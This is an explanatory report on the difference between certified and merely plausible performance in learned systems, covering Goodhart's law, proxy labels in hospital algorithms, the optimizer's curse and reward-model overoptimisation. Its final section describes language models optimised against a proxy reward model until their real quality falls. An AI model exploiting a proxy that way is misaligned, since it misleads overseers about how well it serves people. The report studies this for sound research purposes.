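# Guaranteed and merely plausible performance in learned systems: how to tell them apart

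## What a guarantee is, and what plausible performance is

People rely on many systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect, from measuring instruments to computer models, and they judge them mostly by a good record, a high score or a confident answer. Sometimes an engineer, a statistician or a mathematician has also shown that the system has a certain property under certain conditions. This difference in evidence matters a great deal for learned systems, which are made by having a computer adjust a program until it does well on examples. Such a system can score well and give confident answers even though nobody has shown that it will perform.

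A kitchen scale is a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose a laboratory has tested one from 0 to 5 kg and certified that its readings in that range are never off by more than 3 g. A cook then puts a 9 kg pumpkin on it. The display shows 8.742 kg, in the same format and to the same number of decimal places as it would for a weight within the tested range.

The *target* is what the cook wants to know, the true weight of whatever lies on the pan. The laboratory cannot check that for every pumpkin, so it checks the readings for a set of known test weights. Those readings are a *proxy*, something measurable that people use in place of the target to train, select or judge a system. The certificate is a *guarantee*, a demonstrated statement that a named property holds under named conditions, always or with a stated probability. The conditions (a load of up to 5 kg, a level worktop, a normal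 room temperature) make up the *certified regime*. At 9 kg the scale has only *plausible performance*, which is a good record or a convincing appearance without a guarantee.

Measurement specialists have long worked with this boundary. JCGM, the joint committee that keeps their official vocabulary, defines a "rated operating condition" as one that must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. Regulators also make the boundary visible on trade scales by capping the weight displayed, whereas a learned system has no cut-off unless somebody builds one. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, allows no reading above the maximum capacity plus nine scale steps, so a 5 kg scale with 2 g steps may show no weight above 5.018 kg. In the United States, NIST's *Handbook 44* (2025) sets a general cut-off at 105% of capacity, or 5.25 kg for the same scale.

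### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of a property, a regime, a strength and a trusted base. Any one of them can be inadequate even when the other three are sound.

The *property* is what somebody has shown, and the *specification* is its exact statement. Under OIML's limits for a medium-accuracy scale with 2 g steps, a new instrument may be off by 1 g for loads up to 1 kg. A cook who weighs out 5 g of yeast on it can therefore be off by a fifth even though the scale meets its guarantee. This matters because the guarantee limits the error in grams, while the bread depends on the proportions of its ingredients. For this reason, OIML has makers state a minimum capacity, 40 g for such a scale, below which large relative errors are likely.

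The cook with the pumpkin is outside the *regime* because the load is too heavy, but the regime covers more than load. OIML's accuracy requirements apply between −10 and 40 °C unless the maker marks other limits, and they also have conditions on tilt and supply voltage. A 2 kg load on a badly sloping worktop can be as far outside the regime as a 9 kg load on a level surface, and the problem is much less obvious.

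The *strength* of a guarantee is whether the property holds in every case, with a stated probability, or only on average. A scale that reads 40 g too high half the time and 40 g too low the other half has an average error of zero, but every reading is wrong by 40 g. OIML avoids this problem by applying the error limit to each weighing. A guarantee about 99% of weighings would be stronger than one about the average and weaker than one about every weighing, but the remaining 1% could all fall on humid days.

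The *trusted base* is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If the laboratory's 5 kg test weight actually weighs 4.95 kg, a scale adjusted to it will pass the test but read about 50 g too high at that load. OIML therefore limits the error of a test weight to a third of the error it permits in the scale. The trusted base also includes assumptions. In OIML's worked example of how to approve a family of scale designs, the inspectors test the 1.5 kg and 15 kg models and accept the 5 kg model without testing it. This relies on an assumption about how related scales behave, which is sensible but could be wrong.

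The same parts appear in proposals for guarantees about artificial intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a safety specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. The specification states the property. The world model defines the regime, and because it may be wrong, it also belongs to the trusted base, along with the verifier. The verifier must be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. The guarantees in the paper range in strength from a proof that covers all inputs, through a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, to an estimate of such a bound that converges only with more computation.

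Test results alone provide even weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. This evidence is fairly weak even if driving conditions stay the same, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The inference also assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the new cases and the test cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. Human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. That would be a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it now meets, and the million test miles would have been driven under conditions that no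 longer hold.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known account of why a reliable measure can stop being reliable comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted a quantity they could adjust to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was unsurprising after the oil shock and other upheavals, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked half-jokingly that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He based the remark on limited observation and had no deeper theory behind it.

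Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, gave the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is a figure that people have to hit, or in this report's terms, a proxy under *optimisation pressure*. Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody has selected a system or its outputs for a high proxy score.

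Neither sentence gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an inexact measure. Write the proxy as M = G + noise, where G is the target. Choosing the case with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so G tends to be lower than M, by an amount that depends on the noise and on the number of candidates. Of a hundred scales, the one with the smallest error in a single test won partly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable. It is fairly mild, because in their simple model the winner is still better than average, though not as good as it measured. This effect probably explains some of the central banks' trouble, since the steadiest series in any batch has had some luck. But losing that luck would only bring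 the chosen series back to the level of the others. If the chosen ones really did worst, there was another cause too.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes cases outside the range where anyone has observed the proxy tracking the target. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The pumpkin on the kitchen scale is another example. A cook might reach 9 kg by accident, but a village show that gives a prize for the highest reading reaches that weight every year. The scale may fail because its maker treated its response as a straight line, which works up to 5 kg because the curvature is tiny there, or because the mechanism itself changes, for instance when the loaded beam comes to rest against a stop.

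With *causal* Goodhart, people act on the world to raise the proxy, and the action breaks the proxy's link to the goal. A model of wind speeds may correctly pick out good sites for windmills, but building enough windmills on one site changes the wind there. In the most direct case, a teacher alters students' marks, which raises the marks without the students learning anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with aims of their own. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the bounty. The universities Strathern wrote about are a better documented case, and they have changed little. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics who manage their publication portfolios and fit their research topics to what they think journals expect, some of them just to survive.

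Goodhart later returned to the adversarial case in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies prediction models whose subjects can alter their own data at a cost. In a simplified example, a lender's model adds β points to an applicant's score for each unit of some feature, a point is worth 1 to the applicant, and faking *a* units costs ½*ca*². The applicant does best to fake β/*c* units, which inflates the score by β²/*c*. With many features, the inflation grows with the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting models, penalises exactly that sum, so under this cost assumption it also helps defend against gaming.

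### Why unmeasured behaviour is free to fail

Three scales can agree to the gram from 0 to 5 kg and still differ at 9 kg, where one goes blank, one shows 8.742 kg and one shows 5.4 kg. A factory that tests only up to 5 kg passes all three, and if the part that blanks the display costs a few cents, the factory has a reason to leave it out. The tests constrain the scales only within that range, so their behaviour outside it can be anything. The gap between guaranteed and plausible performance is a Goodhart problem because selection acts on what people measure, and whatever they don't measure stays good only by luck or because it happens to be tied to something they do.

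Training a model is selection of this sort on a vast scale. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that far more predictors fit a finite set of examples than fit the world the examples came from. One image model learned to recognise insects from natural photographs, in which insects mostly sit on leaves. It had come to associate the leaves with the insects, and it could fail on an insect against an unusual background. Nothing in the training examples had penalised that. Maier and colleagues set out the shortfall of a trained model against the best possible one, with L for the average loss on real cases:

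L(trained) − L(best possible) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because the search stops before it has found the best fit, estimation error because the examples are only a sample of the world, and approximation error because the model may be unable to represent the right answer. None of these errors can be negative and in practice none is zero, so a trained model would fall short of even a perfectly stated objective, and the objective is usually only a proxy for the real goal.

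Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare AI models, have the same problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) observes that a high score means few errors on one fixed sample and cannot show how the model will do after a distribution shift. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score does not even show that the model will make few errors on similar new questions.

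Researchers disagree about how badly a proxy fails under heavy optimisation. Maier and colleagues think it plausible that proxy and target then come to oppose each other by default, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always lower target performance, but that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will actually face. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its formal setting, a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy. It also proves that with any smaller amount, under a mild condition, some proxy still improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities stay limited enough. The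 second theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. A developer would still have to find it and work out how tight the limits must be, a problem similar to locating Maier and colleagues' turning point.

### When plausible performance is enough

Many things work without a guarantee. Most home bakers have never seen a certificate for their scale, and their bread is fine. A bad reading ruins a loaf, and they find out the same afternoon. Guarantees matter more when mistakes are more serious or take longer to show. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridges that collapsed had presumably looked about as solid as the others.

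A guarantee can also concern the wrong property, as it did with the yeast. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to prove that an AI system never causes harm, but they concede that neither "harm" nor causation is easy to formalise. A specification is a proxy for what people want, so a system that provably meets a poor specification may still not do what they want. A guarantee that doesn't cover the case at hand is also less useful there than an honest track record. To weigh a 9 kg sack, a shopkeeper would do better with an uncertified scale that has agreed with the mill's weights for ten years than with one certified only up to 5 kg.

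Anyone deciding how far to rely on a system can take the checks in a fixed order. The first is whether people measured the right outcome, because no later check can correct a mistake there. The second is how much optimisation has inflated the score. The third is what the system's stated confidence is worth, which depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The fourth is what kind of guarantee is available: a statistical one from test data, a proof about a neural network (the type of model behind most current AI), a bound on how far an answer lies from the best possible one, or a proof that a computer has checked. These guarantees hold only inside a regime, so the system needs a *monitor*, a component that raises an alarm when the system seems to have left its regime, whether because of one odd input or because conditions have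 changed over time. It also needs a *fallback*, the simpler or safer behaviour that takes over after the alarm. On a trade scale, the overload cut-off is the monitor and the blank display is the fallback.

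## Checking that the measured outcome is the one that matters

A guarantee about a proxy gives no information about the target until someone has shown how closely the proxy tracks it. If a system's prediction is provably within ε of the proxy, and the proxy is always within δ of the target, then the prediction is within ε + δ of the target. Without a value for δ, the proof puts no limit on the prediction's distance from the target, however small ε is. Finding δ requires measuring the target at least some of the time, which people often adopted the proxy to avoid.

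The first step is to identify the decision that somebody will make differently depending on the output. The second is to name the target, the outcome that would make it a good decision. The third is to identify the *label*, the recorded outcome that the developers trained or tested the system to predict. A product's name may describe the target even when its label is something else. The last step is to compare the label with the best available measurements of the target, separately for each group the decision affects, and using only the information people have when they decide. The label can correspond to the target on average but not for a minority, or at the end of a hospital stay but not at the start.

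### Health spending in place of health need

Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The target was health need, but the label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the algorithm predicted from the previous year's insurance claims without using race.

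The researchers had the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm did well for both groups when judged by its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

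The reason was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimated Black patients' need. In the notation above, ε was about the same for both groups, but δ differed. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

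Human review corrected little of this. Doctors helped decide which patients enrolled in the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on patients held out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

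| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three options differ by a few percentage points on the usual measures of accuracy, and a developer could defend any of them. But the choice among them nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help.

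The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019, the manufacturer and the researchers only hoped to put better labels into a future version, so a hospital that uses a successor today should ask for the same comparison on the version it runs.

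### Alerts that follow the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The score is meant to help staff decide whether someone should examine the patient now. An alert is most useful when nobody yet suspects that the patient has sepsis.

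Epic developed and validated its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's documentation reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

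Both sets of figures could be correct, according to one of the study's researchers in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researcher explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital that took 0.76 to 0.83 as the tool's performance in predicting sepsis at the bedside was relying on a measure of how well it predicted billing codes.

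The timing of the alerts was a separate problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score rises at 10:20. At 10:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before the formal onset credits the model with 35 minutes' warning, even though the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert. A program that only copied antibiotic orders would probably do better than chance on the same evaluation.

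Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the original model's performance came from this effect, which they call label leakage. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, close to the earlier outside result. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). With those scores excluded, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about what random alerts would achieve, since sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays. Part of the drop may be because the model has less data early in a stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered something on that list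 before the formal onset, so the scores that mattered were those from before the first order.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and tests both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the original between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers used only predictions made before the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still reached 0.80 to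 0.90. The new version is a real improvement, and most of the leakage seems to be gone.

The evidence on lactate tests is less settled. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when the researchers kept only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, it fell to 0.75. The paper's discussion reports no significant degradation, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. A measure of the model's precision also rose, which suggests that the filter changed the mix of patients, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues found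 a drop of at most 0.02 for lactate. The disagreement matters because a lactate test was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in 47% of the cases that Kamran and colleagues studied.

The label also depends on what clinicians do. In both 2026 studies, Sepsis-3 counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If all the clinicians miss a case, the records show no sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert may also prompt the culture and antibiotic orders that make a patient meet the definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though they found that sepsis rates at their sites stayed about the same after the new version arrived.

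The label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, shown vignettes based on eight real cases, wanted to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The new model's median warning before that onset ranged from 1.9 hours at one health system to 10.3 at another. Eight vignettes are a small sample, but a warning issued before the labelled onset may still come after the point when these clinicians would want to start treatment.

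Results also depend on the definition of sepsis and the hospital. The same scores for the same Massachusetts patients gave AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three established definitions. In the four-site study, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and another needed 37. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original model had done worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

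Even with a good AUC, the nurse still faces a difficult decision. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Neither 2026 study measured whether patients do better, which is the reason for having the model. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that points to better outcomes with Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. That study found its sepsis patients through billing codes, so if staff had become more alert to sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have dropped even without better treatment.

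### What goes wrong when people maximise a proxy

Better labels would have helped in both hospital cases. Philosophers have also asked whether even a fairly good proxy causes problems once people try to maximise it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people with rich, subtle values who enter a setting that offers simple, usually numerical, versions of those values. The simple versions then come to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps.

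Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something is going wrong but thinks it is unclear what. By definition, a proxy leaves out part of what people value, but people still need proxies when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and calls this *proxy failure*. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), where it means any divergence of a proxy from its goal under optimisation.

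In a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the world has several features that people value, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. When the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, reducing it slightly would free resources for a feature the proxy counts, which would raise the proxy further.

In Neth's example, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, the true value is *x* + *y*, and resources limit the choices to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best outcome is *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, with a value of about 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a value of about 4.25. People who start at (3, 3), where the value is 6, end up worse off, while people who start at (2, 2), where the value is 4, end up slightly better off.

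Maximising a proxy doesn't always leave people worse off than they were, so Neth looks for a condition under which it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and it excludes any scale of value with a lower limit. Neth instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which holds if some feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. The result doesn't establish when this will happen, and it assumes that every feature uses up resources.

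Neth and Nguyen are partly answering different questions. If a walker's health keeps improving along with the step count, nothing has gone wrong on Neth's account, but something may have on Nguyen's if steps have replaced health as the reason for walking. Neth's question is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a system, but value capture could explain why bad labels survive. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An industry that judges its products this way has little occasion to notice that cost is only a proxy.

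Neither account fully covers the care-management algorithm. Although nobody was trying to drive spending up, using its label led to places in the programme going to the wrong patients, so the label's link to the outcome that matters was poor even before any heavy optimisation.

### Whether every measure is a proxy

Every measure is a proxy, and a defender of the spending label could argue from this that replacing one with another achieves nothing. A count of chronic conditions stands in for health but misses undiagnosed illnesses. Health need stands in for benefit, because the health systems assumed that the neediest patients would gain most from the programme. Even Kamran and colleagues had to use treatment orders as a stand-in for the moment a doctor first suspects sepsis.

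Some proxies are much closer to the target than others, and people can find out which, for example by comparing measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Insurance spending, diagnoses and blood tests all have errors, but when the diagnoses and several blood tests agree that Black patients are sicker at the same score, an error in any one of them probably doesn't explain the difference. Neth cautions that several proxies together can still miss something that nobody measures, so agreement makes their link to the target more credible but doesn't prove it.

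Neth also gives a rule for how much effort a better measure is worth. The gain from pursuing the real goal is the true value of the best achievable outcome minus the true value of the outcome that maximising the proxy would produce. In the example with happiness and beauty, the gain is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Measuring and pursuing the real goal is worthwhile if doing so means giving up less value than this. In practice nobody knows the value of the best achievable outcome exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide. For the care-management programme, a different label reduced the measured bias by 84%, and the manufacturer could test it with the data and training process it already had.

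## Estimating how much optimisation has inflated the score

Even a well-chosen proxy overestimates the quality of anything chosen for its high score. The size of the overestimate depends on the number of candidates and the kind of errors the proxy makes. In bad cases, it grows until selecting more strongly for the proxy makes the real outcome worse.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, such as versions of a model or answers to one question. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each candidate's test score is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and the developer keeps the candidate with the highest score.

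A score is the sum of a value and an error, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, and error accounts for the other 1.77.

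The test's average error is zero for a candidate chosen in advance. It becomes positive only because the developer selects candidates by their test scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an executive picks the project with the highest estimated value and finds, on average, that it is worth less than estimated. The effect is a quantitative version of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

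The optimizer's curse is worst when the candidates are equally good, because then only luck separates them. With errors of standard deviation 1, the best-looking of three equal options falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When the options really differ, the best-looking one is more often the best, but the average shortfall shrinks slowly. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation that had understated this shortfall. For three options whose true values lie 1 apart, it is 0.54 (originally 0.22). When the values lie 2 apart, it is still 0.21 (originally 0.05), even though the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

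The remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each score back towards the average. If true values have mean μ and variance τ², and the error variance is s², then

corrected value = μ + b × (score − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

In the example b is ½, so 3.55 becomes 1.77. If every candidate has the same error variance, the correction changes only the performance the developer should expect, not the ranking, but if the variances differ it can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose one candidate scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.2 on a longer test with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 1.5 and 1.76, so the developer should choose the second candidate despite its lower raw score.

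The hard part is estimating τ² and s². Measuring the same candidate several times gives an estimate of s², and subtracting that from the variance of all the scores gives an estimate of τ². *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving language model prompts, does something similar with results from a deployed system. The noise there was larger than the real differences between prompts, so the correction was substantial. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the method that best removes the bias from the winner's estimate may not be the one that minimises regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong candidate.

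Training selects the decision rule that performs best on a set of data, so the rule will, on average, do worse on new data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this the optimizer's curse and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

### Why the tail of the error matters

With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's score averages 4.58 and its true value 2.29. More selection still increases the true value, which remains half the score. This depends on the error being normal, and especially on its *tail*, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A normal distribution has a *light* tail, so a score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from a value of 4 and an error of 4 as from a value of 0 and an error of 8. With a *heavy* tail, the most likely explanation for an extreme score is an ordinary candidate with an enormous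 error.

A software bug can produce much the same effect. Suppose that the test in the example also adds 20 points, by mistake, to one candidate in a thousand. A group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a candidate, which then wins whatever its quality, and the winner's expected true value falls from 1.77 to about 1.6. In a group of 1,000 the chance is 63%. The winner's average score has now risen from about 5 to about 15, but its expected true value has fallen to just under 1. (With far more candidates there would be several affected ones, and the test could pick a good one from among them, because the bug adds the same 20 points to each. A heavy tail offers no such relief, since a still larger error is always possible.)

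El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They called Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign case and dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They modelled increasing optimisation pressure by keeping only the cases that score above a cut-off *t* and letting *t* rise.

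| Case | The goal as the cut-off rises | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but its correlation with the score among the remaining cases falls to zero | Goal and error jointly normal, with more variance in the goal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
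| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponentially distributed goal, heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is low |

In the benign case, the average goal among the remaining cases approaches *t* × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is *t*/2, the same half as before. In the running example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 among all candidates but only 0.27 among those scoring above 4, about one in 430. The order among the leaders in a ranking is therefore mostly noise, even though they are good as a group.

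Light tails alone don't guarantee that the goal rises with the score. In the formula, a + c must also be positive, which Majka and El-Mhamdi ensure by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −¼, and the goal falls as the score rises. An ordinary validation study would expose that proxy, because it would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start.

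The strong case is harder to detect. For example, job applicants might exaggerate more the weaker their records are, so that the most impressive applications come from the weakest people. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*^(k−1), where *t* is the cut-off and a larger k means a lighter tail. With k = 3, doubling the cut-off cuts the average goal to a quarter. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the average fall faster here, whereas in the weak case a heavier tail makes things worse.

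All of this is of limited use to somebody with an ordinary test set, because extreme errors are rare in it. Hard optimisation finds them, so the practical way to learn about the tail of the error distribution is to optimise and see what errors appear.

### Measuring the decline in reward models

Researchers could do that conveniently with language models. A *reward model* is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then optimise a language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is the proxy, and asking people to judge the answers at every stage of the optimisation would be expensive.

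Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose ratings they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how the real score changed.

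They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In *reinforcement learning*, training repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that the proxy rates highly. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimised model π and the initial model π₀:

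KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all possible answers y.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised model from the original is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give one time in a thousand has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

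With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the initial model's average:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α controls the early gain and β controls how quickly it erodes. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a score of β times that distance, and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. As Gao and colleagues note, the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

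A riddle from the experiment shows what overoptimisation looks like. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

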